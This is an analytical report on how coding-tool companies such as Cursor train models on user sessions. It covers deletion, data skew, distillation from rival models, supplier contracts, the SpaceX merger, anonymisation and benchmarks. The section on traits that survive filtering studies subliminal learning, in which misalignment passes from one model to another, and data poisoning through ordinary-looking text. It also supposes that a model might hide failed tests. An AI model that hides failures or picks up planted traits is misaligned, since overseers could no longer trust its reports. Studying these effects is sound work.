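To remove a session exactly, Cursor would have to go back to the last checkpoint before it and train again without it. With an update every five hours, a deletion request that arrived three weeks after the session would mean redoing about 100 updates. Even that wouldn't remove it exactly, because the later batches contain users' reactions to checkpoints that the deleted session had influenced, and nobody knows how those users would have reacted to slightly different checkpoints.

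A company can train the model to stop producing particular content, which researchers call unlearning. This can suppress a known password, but it's hard to show that no other prompt would produce it.

How much private data there is to remove depends on the kind of training. Continued pretraining trains the model on every token of the code, so the model can memorise a password, especially one that appears many times. RL of the kind Cursor describes for Tab reinforces only what the model wrote, so the model is unlikely to learn to repeat a password that the agent only read in a file. But if the agent copied the password into a settings file and the developer kept the edit, training would make the model more likely to write that exact text again.

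A company that uses customers' sessions only for RL has a smaller deletion problem than one that also uses their code for pretraining. Cursor's terms permit both uses when Privacy Mode is off.

The companies' deletion promises mostly concern stored data. Cursor's entry in Slack's app directory (Slack, *Cursor*) commits the company to removing or anonymising customer data when a customer leaves or asks for deletion, with some legal exceptions, but doesn't mention trained models. Musk's promise that "zero anything whatsoever will remain" would be very hard to keep if any of the Grok Build uploads had reached training, though there's no evidence that they did. Companies also can't easily recall data they have passed on, which is one reason the reports of Cursor data reaching SpaceX matter.

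The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. It's less clear what that right requires once a model has been trained on the data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data can't always be treated as anonymous. So a company that deletes its stored copies of the data may still have duties relating to the model.

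One remedy would be for companies to hold sessions for 30 days before training on them, which would give most people who quickly changed their minds time to withdraw. This would work for pretraining, where old code is about as useful as new code, but it would rule out real-time RL in its present form, which needs fresh data.

### Whose sessions are left

Enterprise opt-outs also skew the training data toward individual users, because Copilot excludes its business customers and Cursor turns Privacy Mode on by default for enterprise customers. Individual users include many professionals, but probably fewer people who work on huge old codebases or under strict review. Cursor earns much of its revenue from businesses, so its most important customers may contribute the least training data.

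Suppose businesses account for 60% of all sessions, and half of their sessions involve a very large codebase, compared with 10% of individuals' sessions. Large codebases then make up 34% of real use. If every business opts out of training, they make up only 10% of the training data, so a model that does badly on them would lose little reward.

The company could correct for this by counting each large-codebase session 3.4 times and every other session about 0.73 times. The proportions would then match real use, but the results would be noisier, with 100,000 weighted sessions giving only about as much precision as 61,000 ordinary ones. This also works only if an individual's large project resembles a bank's. If banks reject quick fixes that individuals accept, reweighting the individuals' sessions won't reveal the difference.

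Individuals who turn on Privacy Mode may also be more careful about security than those who don't, which may make them more likely to notice that a date fix is wrong or that an edit exposes a password. Their corrections would then be among the most useful, but the model would not be trained on them. None of the companies appears to have published data that would test this.

Companies that train on user sessions could measure part of the difference between the sessions they may train on and those they may not, without reading anyone's code. Cognition, for example, improves its services using records of how long customers use its products and which features they choose. A company with such records could compare the two groups of sessions, then write synthetic tasks for whatever is missing from the sessions it may train on. It could also publish the share of sessions that are eligible for training,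 so that business customers would know how far the model had learned from work like theirs.

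## Sessions run on rival models and the contracts that restrict their use

A user's consent alone doesn't determine whether a company is allowed to train on a session that ran on another company's model. Cursor lets developers choose Claude or GPT instead of Composer, and when they do, a competitor's model writes much of the session trace.

Suppose the developer with the invoice bug chooses Claude in Cursor. Claude changes six lines in the time-zone function, and the developer accepts them but rewrites two the next day. Anthropic runs the model, but its servers handle only the requests and replies. Cursor, which sells a model that competes with Claude, can record the whole process, including which lines the developer kept.

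### What each part of the record can teach

Training Composer to reproduce Claude's messages, tool calls and code is distillation. It can transfer the most ability, because every token is an example of what Claude does next. A session of 20 steps, each with 1,000 tokens of output, provides 20,000 examples. If Composer would typically have given each token a probability of 80%, the session contains about 6,400 bits of information new to Composer (20,000 × log₂(1/0.8)). Much of that information reflects Claude's wording rather than its skill. Cursor also gets only the tokens Claude picked, without the probabilities of the alternatives, and often only a summary of Claude's reasoning.

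The developer's decision to accept or reject the patch provides at most one bit of information, and about half a bit if users accept 90% of patches. Cursor can't use that decision to reward Composer directly, because Composer didn't write the patch. It could train a scoring model to predict which patches users accept, then use that model to score Composer's attempts. This would mostly teach Composer what users prefer. But if Cursor used the decisions to choose which of Claude's patches Composer should imitate, it would be distilling Claude again, only without the patches users rejected.

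The developer rewrote two of the six lines of code, but the other four are still Claude's. Cursor could avoid copying those four by training Composer only on the developer's two lines, or by training it to prefer them to the lines they replaced. Either method would transfer little of Claude's ability, though it would show Composer where Claude fell short.

Cursor could also keep only the task and have Composer attempt it from scratch. In the simplest case, this transfers none of Claude's ability. But Claude's work can still influence the training if Cursor uses the accepted patch as the reference answer, because Composer is then rewarded for matching Claude's patch. Requests made partway through a session also come with code that Claude has already changed.

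Cursor's reinforcement learning for Composer uses the model's own attempts, so it doesn't require text from a rival model. There is no public evidence that Cursor trained Composer on Claude's or GPT's answers, but the company hasn't disclosed enough about its training data to rule this out.

### Owning an output without being free to train on it

Under the public business terms that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025, the customer owns the model's outputs and receives any rights the supplier has in them, but accepts limits on how it may use them. A company can therefore own a patch the model wrote and still break its contract by training on it.

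Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or service, including by training competing models, unless Anthropic approves. Its usage policy also forbids training a model on prompts and results without permission. OpenAI's terms forbid using outputs to develop models that compete with its products, with an exception for models that classify or organise data, provided the customer doesn't distribute or sell them.

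The difference in wording matters for the four kinds of training. The last two columns give the likely reading, which no court appears to have tested for a coding agent.

| What Cursor would train on | Ability it can transfer | OpenAI's public terms | Anthropic's public terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's text and tool calls | Most | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The user's correction | Little, unless it includes the model's lines | Depends on how much output remains | Probably forbidden |
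| Accepting or rejecting the patch | Very little | Unclear | Probably forbidden |
| The task, with a new answer | None, if nothing from the old answer remains | Probably allowed | Unclear |

The line between permitted and prohibited training is hard to draw for scoring models. If Cursor trained one on users' reactions to GPT's patches and kept it in-house, it might fit OpenAI's exception for classifiers. But using it to improve Composer would still help build a competing model, which the main rule forbids.

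These clauses also bind only the parties to the contract. If a developer publishes Claude's invoice fix on GitHub, another company that never agreed to Anthropic's terms can train on it. Public code now contains a lot of model-written work, so anyone who trains on recent repositories probably trains on some of it. Copyright may not help the supplier much, because US law requires a human author and the supplier has already assigned its rights in the output to the customer.

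Large customers often have their own contracts. Read literally, the ban on competing products in Anthropic's public terms would cover Cursor, which competes with Claude Code. Anthropic has supplied Cursor for years, so it must have approved the arrangement in some form. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* confirms that OpenAI had a "custom agreement" with Cursor, which neither company has published. That agreement might allow some training that the public terms forbid, or it might be stricter. Without its text, proof that Cursor had trained on GPT's outputs wouldn't establish a breach.

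### Anthropic and Windsurf

Suppliers have cut off coding tools without accusing them of copying. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said it had received less than five days' notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a TechCrunch event that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

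International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* describes Anthropic as blocking Windsurf's access to Claude, but users could still connect with their own API keys. Anthropic restored direct access in July, after Cognition, rather than OpenAI, bought Windsurf. Windsurf's SWE-1 model was on the market throughout, but the likely owner had changed, which suggests that Anthropic was more concerned about supplying OpenAI than about Windsurf training its own models.

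### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

OpenAI gave Cursor much more notice. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would wind down the contract and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. That was 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed. The contract also gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI would keep its existing models in Cursor until the shutoff but not supply new ones.

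OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI under Musk's ownership and Musk had admitted that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI also said it had a new level of responsibility for how customers used Astra, its forthcoming model. It said it had "enormous respect" for Cursor's team and didn't accuse them of anything.

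The Twitter precedent is weak evidence about model outputs. According to The Decoder, as relayed by International Business Times, OpenAI had been paying Twitter about $2 million a year for its full feed of posts, and Musk ended the arrangement because he thought the price was too low. That may show that he doesn't keep to contracts he dislikes, but unlike the xAI precedent, it doesn't involve training on a supplier's outputs.

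Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that the companies were talking and that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". He put OpenAI's share at about 5% of user traffic, in a post that The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reproduces. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) gives the figure as 5% of customers, but a much larger share of customers could use GPT occasionally and still produce only 5% of the traffic. Musk replied that he "couldn't care less".

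Even after a shutoff, developers could have used GPT in Cursor for chat and agent requests by connecting their own OpenAI accounts, though not for Tab, Auto or cloud agents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). Those requests would still have passed through Cursor's servers, so Cursor could have kept receiving GPT's answers and, with Privacy Mode off, storing them. The developer would have been OpenAI's customer for those requests, and Cursor's custom contract with OpenAI might no longer have applied. If OpenAI's main worry was Cursor training on GPT's outputs, ending that contract could have left OpenAI with less control over that training.

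### What happened on 12 November

Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended Cursor's access to its models on the day it was due to end, without setting a new end date. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps OpenAI's models in the editor, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra.

Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) reports that the agreement puts stronger protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI also credited "important technical progress" by both teams. It didn't explain what the protections are. They could keep GPT sessions out of training data or make it harder to collect answers in bulk, but this is guesswork. The financial terms are also secret, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned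 Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

OpenAI also hasn't explained why it came to trust a company it had distrusted three months earlier. TechCrunch, as relayed by Clubic, guesses that the motives are commercial. On this account, OpenAI wants revenue before it goes public, while SpaceX may want OpenAI's models in a product that cost it $60 billion and may want OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. Better technical safeguards could also have changed OpenAI's mind, but they are unpublished, so outsiders can't judge them.

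### Musk's testimony

The admission OpenAI cited came in spring 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. Under cross-examination, Musk acknowledged that xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own. Awesome Agents' *Musk Admits Grok Used OpenAI Models* reports that he said xAI had "partly" done so. He also called the practice standard in the industry.

Musk's sworn testimony is much stronger evidence of distillation by xAI than a competitor's accusation. But OpenAI goes further than the testimony when it describes Musk as admitting a violation of its terms, because whether xAI broke a contract depends on which terms applied and what the outputs were for. "Partly" could mean anything from a few test questions to a large part of Grok's training data. The testimony concerns xAI before it had any connection with Cursor, so it isn't evidence about how Cursor trained Composer.

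### Claude's possible route into Composer through Kimi

Composer could have learned from Claude through its base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, even if Cursor never trained on a Claude session. In a February 2026 post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with it. Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot and said they targeted abilities such as coding, tool use and agentic reasoning. Its evidence included request details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

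Moonshot doesn't appear to have published a reply. Anthropic hasn't released its records, so outsiders have to rely on the claims of a company that competes with Moonshot. The false user accounts alone don't prove distillation, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and an engineer there who only wanted help with code would also need to hide where the request came from. Millions of exchanges focused on particular abilities are harder to explain as ordinary coding help, though some could have been tests comparing Claude with Kimi.

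If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the 15.5 trillion on which it says it trained the original Kimi K2. But a small amount of well-chosen data can have a large effect late in training. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that training other companies' models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 model, made them much better at reasoning. Moonshot allegedly collected more than four times as many exchanges.

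If Moonshot trained K2.5 on these exchanges, Claude's answers indirectly shaped Composer, because Cursor started from K2.5's parameters. Some of the skill with tools that made Kimi attractive could then have come from Claude. Cursor's later training changed the parameters but wasn't designed to remove what Kimi had learned from any particular source.

Anthropic didn't establish publicly which Kimi model, if any, had trained on the exchanges. K2.5 came out in late January 2026, so anything Moonshot collected after it finished training that model can't have reached Composer 2 or 2.5 through it. Cursor's legal position also differs from Moonshot's. Downloading open weights doesn't bind a company to Anthropic's terms, although Cursor's custom contract with Anthropic could include a promise about the models it builds on.

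### Traits that survive filtering

Distillation can pass on a model's preferences as well as its abilities. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a second copy of the same base model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned owls.

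They found the same effect with a more worrying trait. They trained a teacher model to write insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and had it generate more lists of numbers. After they removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls. In further experiments, traits also passed through filtered code and written reasoning.

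The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's output changes when its parameters change. The teacher's output then differs from the untrained student's by about JΔ. A training step of size η that reduces this difference moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether this is in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

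Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer. This is true whatever the training text is about, so filtering the text doesn't reliably help. But the result applies only to small steps, and J describes both models only if they started with the same parameters.

Claude and Kimi have different base models, so this research gives little reason to expect hidden traits to pass from one to the other through filtered data. Kimi could still have learned visible traits from Claude's answers, such as how it plans a task or when it refuses. Composer inherited Kimi's parameters, so Kimi's traits could have passed to it without any training on Kimi's answers.

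The condition does hold between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, which start from the same Kimi checkpoint. If Composer 2 sometimes hid failed tests and Cursor used its sessions as demonstrations for Composer 2.5, they could pass on some of that behaviour even if Cursor first removed every session with a false report. Cursor hasn't said that it trained Composer 2.5 this way, and later RL might weaken the inherited behaviour. But a company that reuses its own model's sessions should test the new model as well as filter the data.

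Transfer may not always require a shared base model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., 2026) adapted the method to plant attitudes through ordinary-looking text, and reports that it worked across different models, even after another model had paraphrased every example. This makes a different base model a less reliable protection, though it doesn't show that Claude's traits reach Kimi by accident, because the study concerned deliberate poisoning of training data.

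### Supplier contracts as a form of oversight

A supplier can act faster than most regulators. Anthropic reduced Windsurf's access within days, and OpenAI could immediately withhold new models from Cursor without having to prove a breach. Suppliers also see their own traffic, which is how Anthropic says it found the accounts it linked to Moonshot. OpenAI says it uses custom contracts with large partners partly to make sure an integration "provides for safety at scale", so these agreements may contain safety duties that the public can't see.

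Both coding-tool disputes began with a change of owner, or the prospect of one. Neither supplier alleged that SWE-1 or Composer was dangerous, or publicly asked for test results before restoring access. The public clauses on competing models are meant to stop customers from training a competitor, so they also set no conditions for doing it safely. A company that trains only on open weights and synthetic tasks could comply with all of these clauses and still release an agent that helps with cyberattacks.

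Commercial interests can also lead two suppliers to treat the same customer in opposite ways. Engadget reports that when OpenAI announced the cutoff, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Both suppliers faced the same new owner and the same sworn admission about distillation. Anthropic stood to gain a rival's customers, and it reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity. It may also have had better contractual protection than OpenAI, but no public evidence shows that.

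The threat of a cutoff is weakest against the companies that have gone furthest in training their own models. A supplier with 5% of Cursor's traffic can't demand much. If it cuts Cursor off, some users of its model will switch to Cursor's own model, Composer, which may have fewer safeguards.

Bans on use by competitors can hinder safety work, because testing a rival's model may violate them. When Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, it told WIRED that it would still allow benchmarking and safety evaluations. Suppliers could write that exception into their standard terms. They could also require any customer that trains its own agent to publish safety tests of each major release and disclose whether sessions run on the supplier's model contributed to it. Anthropic and OpenAI would have a commercial reason to enforce the disclosure requirement, and users would benefit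 from both requirements.

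## The use of Cursor's data in SpaceX's Grok models

On 8 July 2026, SpaceXAI and Cursor released Grok 4.5, a general-purpose model they had trained together. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", including records of developers working with agents. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, didn't complete its purchase of Cursor until 14 August, so SpaceXAI was still a separate company when it began selling a model trained on sessions that users had shared with Cursor.

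### From compute deal to purchase

SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership on 21 April. SpaceX would let Cursor use its AI unit's chips, and in return it got an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If SpaceX decided not to buy, it would pay $10 billion for the collaboration. Cursor would then have stayed independent, but SpaceX would have kept whatever Grok had learned from Cursor's users.

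In its announcement, Cursor said that it was "bottlenecked by compute" and wanted to train larger models on Colossus, xAI's computing cluster, but it didn't mention Grok or user data. SpaceX described a broader agreement in its filing for the quarter ending 30 June. Under that agreement, the companies would also improve existing models, including Grok, and develop new ones together, according to *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving* (onyxdigital, 2026). onyxdigital objects that few Cursor users would look for this in a securities filing. The filing also came too late to warn them before Grok 4.5's release, because it covers a quarter that ended eight days earlier.

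Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Warns Staffers to Limit Contact With Cursor Employees* (2026) reports that xAI's general counsel, James Burnham, told staff in May to limit contact with Cursor's employees to what the technical partnership required. He may have done so because competition law generally stops a buyer from taking control of a company before a purchase goes through. Joint training was part of the partnership, so it could continue.

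In the launch coverage, Axios' *Scoop* wrongly described SpaceXAI as having already acquired Cursor, while Peers' *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* correctly called Cursor a "soon-to-be subsidiary". The companies also released Grok 4.6 before the purchase closed, on 12 August.

### Which terms could cover the data

Neither company appears to have explained which terms allowed Cursor's data to be used to train Grok. Cursor's strongest argument would be that its terms already let it train its models on sessions from users with Privacy Mode off, and that Grok 4.5 is one of its models because Cursor helped train it. But SpaceXAI sells Grok 4.5 under its own brand, and someone who agreed in 2025 to help improve a code editor would hardly have expected their sessions to train a model sold under another company's brand.

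Cursor could also have treated SpaceXAI as a contractor. It had already shared session traces with its supplier Fireworks. Treating SpaceXAI the same way would make sense if it had only run computers on Cursor's instructions, but SpaceXAI was also improving its own model.

Penn (2026), who isn't a lawyer, argues in *Warning* that the business-transfer clauses in both companies' privacy policies let SpaceX take over existing user data without asking for new consent. These clauses are a natural basis for passing on data when a purchase closes, but a weaker one for training that finished more than a month earlier. However, companies often write such clauses to cover pending sales too.

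In Europe, a company that collects personal data for one purpose can generally use it for another only if the new purpose is compatible or people give new consent. Whether training Grok is compatible with improving Cursor is debatable. Grok 4.5 wasn't available in the EU at launch, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026), but this didn't restrict whose sessions could be used to train it.

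Cursor doesn't appear to have told users before the launch that they had a new reason to turn on Privacy Mode.

### What the companies call the data

SpaceXAI published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) six days after the launch. It makes Cursor's contribution seem much smaller than the launch post does.

| Where | Description of the data |
|---|---|
| Cursor's launch post | "trillions of tokens", covering "user interactions with codebases and software tools" |
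| Cursor's product page | "real developer-agent interactions" |
| Model card, main account of training | Public data, internally generated data and other data to which SpaceXAI has rights; no mention of Cursor |
| Model card, footnote | "anonymized Cursor workflow data", used for "supplemental training" |

"Trillions" means at least two trillion tokens. The invoice session priced earlier would contain about 40,000 tokens of distinct text without the repeated input. Two trillion tokens would equal the distinct text in 50 million such sessions, or about 13% of the 15.5 trillion tokens Moonshot used to train the original Kimi K2.

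Both descriptions could be accurate, although the total is large for a supplement. "Supplemental" may refer to a separate stage after the main pretraining, and the total may include ordinary code files or repeated passes over the same sessions.

Cursor's account suggests that Grok 4.5 learned to predict the text of users' sessions. It describes the session data as part of the mix from which the model learned how developers and agents work. It separately describes a different source for reinforcement learning, in which engineers specified a problem and a way to check the answer, and groups of agents built the environment. Cursor had previously documented only the use of customers' reactions as rewards, which carries less risk that a model will memorise private text.

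Many of those sessions may have run on Claude or GPT. If the companies left those models' answers in the training data, they distilled their suppliers' models into Grok, possibly on a very large scale. Neither company has said whether it removed those answers. IDC (2026) sees the common ownership of Cursor and Grok as a reason for OpenAI to examine this risk, which helps to explain OpenAI's planned withdrawal. However, IDC notes that nobody has accused Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models.

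Cursor disclosed that an earlier copy of its own codebase had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor left that benchmark out of its launch results and said it had removed the data for future models. The private code had got past the companies' checks even though Cursor, its owner, was helping to run the training.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes joint training on a new, larger base model, followed by longer RL on tasks that take many hours. It doesn't mention user data, but a launch page can easily omit a data source, so it's unclear whether Grok 4.7 was trained on Cursor's sessions.

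### What anonymising a coding session would take

SpaceXAI's footnote doesn't explain what "anonymized" means, or whether Cursor removed identifying details before SpaceXAI received the data. Even the small invoice job would need a lot of cleaning:

| Part of the session | What someone would have to remove |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Names of colleagues, customers and unreleased products |
| File paths | The developer's username and the company's name |
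| Code | Passwords, access keys, internal server addresses and copyright notices |
| Terminal output | Machine names and any customer records that a test printed |
| Sample invoices | Names, addresses and bank details |
| Project history | Authors' email addresses and passwords deleted long ago |

Software can find much of this. It can also replace a company's name with the same invented name throughout a project, so that the code still runs. But no scanner catches everything. If 1% of 50 million sessions contained a password and the scanner caught 99.9% of them, 500 sessions would still contain one.

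In autumn 2026, an attacker used a key that Fireworks had exposed to copy Cursor session traces, mostly from 2025, out of storage the two companies shared. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says the traces came from sessions outside Privacy Mode, which Cursor was permitted to use for training. A small number still contained login credentials. Fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed, but the attacker used credentials from the traces to get into some of Cursor's internal tools. From there, the attacker stole more credentials and put a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours.

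The theft shows that Cursor had failed to remove every secret from data it kept for training and shared with another firm. Cursor hasn't said that these traces went into Grok, so the theft isn't evidence of how well anyone cleaned Grok's training data.

A project can also identify its owner after every name is gone. As Playtech's *Grok Build a încărcat codul complet al utilizatorilor în cloud* points out, a codebase can reveal how a company's systems fit together, which outside services it uses and what products it hasn't released yet. Suppose the invoice program handles Portuguese tax, sells ferry tickets, calculates harbour fees, uses an unusual database and takes payments through a small provider. If each feature appeared in one company's code in 20, and they were unrelated, only one company in 3.2 million would have all five:

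(1/20)^5 = 1/3,200,000

In reality, companies that sell ferry tickets are much more likely than other companies to pay harbour fees, so these five features would narrow the search less than that. But a large project has hundreds of features, and a former employee might recognise it from two or three. Companies training models can't simply scramble a program's structure to prevent this, because much of what they want the model to learn is how the program's parts fit together.

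Anonymising also does little to protect trade secrets. If the ferry company has a secret formula for setting fares, a model that reproduces the formula reveals it whether or not it names the company. Leaving out code that appears in only one customer's projects would protect such secrets better, but would also exclude some unusual and useful examples.

The companies could test whether the model leaks users' code by planting unique, harmless strings in projects, with the owners' consent. After training, they would give the model the surrounding code and check whether it produced the strings. They don't appear to have published such a test for Grok 4.5.

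### The investigation by Cursor's staff

In October 2026, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* traced the investigation to a potential problem that Cursor engineers discovered in the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, a personal agent that Cursor was developing while its sale to SpaceX was pending. Kay had earlier reported in *Cursor Maps Out Branding, Other Changes as SpaceX Acquisition Nears* that a general-purpose agent code-named "Sand" might take the Grok Bot name.

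The headline and public summary establish that staff investigated, but not that confidential data reached SpaceX or that anyone trained a model on it. Neither company appears to have published the outcome of the investigation. The companies had themselves announced that Grok 4.5 used Cursor data, and the report doesn't show that anything improper went into that model.

The risk of training on user sessions would grow with a general-purpose agent. A coding agent mostly reads code, while a general-purpose agent may also read email, contracts and staff records. That material would be harder to clean and would involve many more people who hadn't agreed to the use of their data.

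### Why merge, and what it changes for users

Cursor's case for joining SpaceX rests mainly on computing power. When the purchase closed, Cursor said it would have access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips used to train models, and could offer customers stronger models at lower cost. Grok 4.5's launch prices give this some support. At $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, the invoice session would have cost $0.92, compared with $2.50 on Claude Opus 4.8 and $2.60 on GPT-5.6 Sol for the same number of tokens. Composer 2.5 was cheaper still, at $0.25.

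Cursor could in principle have rented the chips and trained only Composer on its users' sessions. kwokchain's *Cursor and SpaceX* (2026) argues that this would never have suited Elon Musk, who wanted his own leading coding agent rather than rental income. The essay also argues that the companies probably couldn't have stayed separate and shared the resulting models, because a coding model can't be separated from the product around it. Cursor's training of Composer inside a copy of its editor supports this second point. The claim about Musk's aims is consistent with Gizmodo's *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, which reports, based on anonymous accounts of an August meeting, that he bought Cursor to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

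The partnership has produced competitive models, though not the best ones. Cursor reports CursorBench 4.0 scores of 40.4% for Grok 4.6, 46.3% for Grok 4.7 and 51.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Neither Cursor nor SpaceXAI appears to have compared a Grok model trained with user sessions against one trained without them. It's therefore hard to judge how much users' data contributed, since the gains could come more from the extra chips, the larger base model or the longer RL.

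The clearest change for Cursor users is that their sessions can now influence a model used well beyond coding tools. SpaceXAI offers Grok 4.5 through its own API, add-ins for Microsoft Office and services such as OpenRouter and Cloudflare, and it planned to add the model to X. A developer's corrections to an invoice program can now help improve a product for people who have never used a code editor. Those people may benefit, but the developer agreed to share the sessions with a company that made coding tools.

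The merger may also improve safety oversight. SpaceXAI is a frontier developer with a safety framework, and it published tests of Grok 4.5's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas Cursor's published tests for Composer mostly concern the quality of its work. But a model could pass all of these safety tests after training on code whose owner never agreed to share it, because the tests measure what the model can do. SpaceXAI had also uploaded whole repositories through Grok Build the same summer, which gives users a reason to want firmer promises about their data.

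Cursor could ask users separately about training its coding models and training Grok. It could apply the answer about Grok only to sessions recorded afterward, and publish the date from which sessions became eligible. SpaceX would have less data to train on, but it would no longer need to rely on permission that users gave before SpaceX had a connection with Cursor.

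## How these models are tested before release

Cursor and Cognition test their models in three ways. They use private task suites, which are sets of problems that each company collects and keeps to itself. They also use public benchmarks, which let outsiders repeat the test, but the answers may be online. Finally, they run A/B tests on live users, so some users do real work with a model that may be worse than the old one.

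Live tests can catch faults that the other two miss. Jain says Cursor uses them to find cases where the agent's output passes a grader but doesn't work well for developers.

### CursorBench

Cursor tests its models on CursorBench, a private benchmark built from its own engineers' sessions. Each task is a request an engineer made, and the reference solution is the code the engineer committed. The requests are too vague to have one right answer, so AI agents grade the results. Cursor replaces tasks every few months as developers ask for harder things.

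In an example from the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, an engineer complains that a job reports "failed after 3 attempts" although the second and third attempts succeeded. The agent gets the relevant code and the production logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a build tool that translated the code incorrectly, so an error from the first attempt carried over into the later ones. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a task that consists of an error trace and the word "fix".

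CursorBench covers code quality, efficiency and how the agent interacts with the developer, but the headline score is for correctness. Cursor averages it over several passes. These were the results for three Composer models and their rivals around the time of each release:

| Model | Score | Rivals | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2% | Opus 4.5: 48.4%; GPT-5.2: 56.5% | 3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | Opus 4.6: 58.2%; GPT-5.3 Codex: 59.1%; GPT-5.4: 63.9% | 3 |
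| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | Opus 4.7: 61.6% by default, 64.8% at maximum effort; GPT-5.5: 64.3% at extra-high effort | 3.1 |

The last row comes from Cursor's product page. The scores behind Composer 2.5's apparent gain of only two points aren't comparable, because version 3.1 has harder tasks. Even the same model can score differently on a new version. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on version 4.0 and 48.6% on version 4.1, which changed some tasks and gave agents more time.

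Small differences between scores on the same version may also be noise, as Cursor acknowledges on its leaderboard. If the suite had 300 tasks, chance in which tasks Cursor picked would typically move a 60% score by about three points. Composer 2.5's 1.6-point lead over Opus 4.7's default setting is therefore weak evidence that Composer 2.5 is better.

Cursor's method of collecting tasks may also leave out the hardest ones. A request can enter the suite by this method only if it led to code that an engineer committed, so the method misses requests that no agent could complete.

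### A contestant that writes the test

Cursor writes the benchmark's tasks, decides when to replace them, runs the harness and sells some of the models it ranks. Even if the grading is fair, Composer has an advantage because Cursor trained it in the same harness on tasks meant to resemble its users' work.

Anthropic calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it offers every major company's models alongside its own. The claim has some merit, since Cursor would annoy customers by steering them to a bad model, but Anthropic made it in an article promoting its own model, Claude Fable 5.

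The CursorBench rankings don't look rigged. GPT-5.4 beat Cursor's Composer 2, and on the leaderboard of 1 December 2026, seven models from Google and Anthropic scored higher than Grok 4.7, which Cursor helped to train. That leaderboard includes no Composer model, so it doesn't show how Composer 2.5 would do on the newer tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also publishes CursorBench scores, but it copies them from Cursor without rerunning the test.

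Companies keep test tasks private to stop models from training on the answers, but this doesn't always work. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* said that using Cursor's own sessions avoided the problem completely, but a copy of Cursor's codebase was later accidentally included in Grok 4.5's training data.

### What outsiders measured

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and averages three benchmarks into a Coding Agent Index. In May 2026, its *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) ranked Composer 2.5 third with 62 points, behind Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with 66 and GPT-5.5 in Codex with 65, both at high effort settings. Composer 2 had scored 48. The Batch gives figures one point higher for both Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.7.

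Most of the 14-point gain came from one benchmark:

| Benchmark | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA | 12% | 47% |
| Terminal-Bench v2 | 64% | 66% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 69% | 72% |

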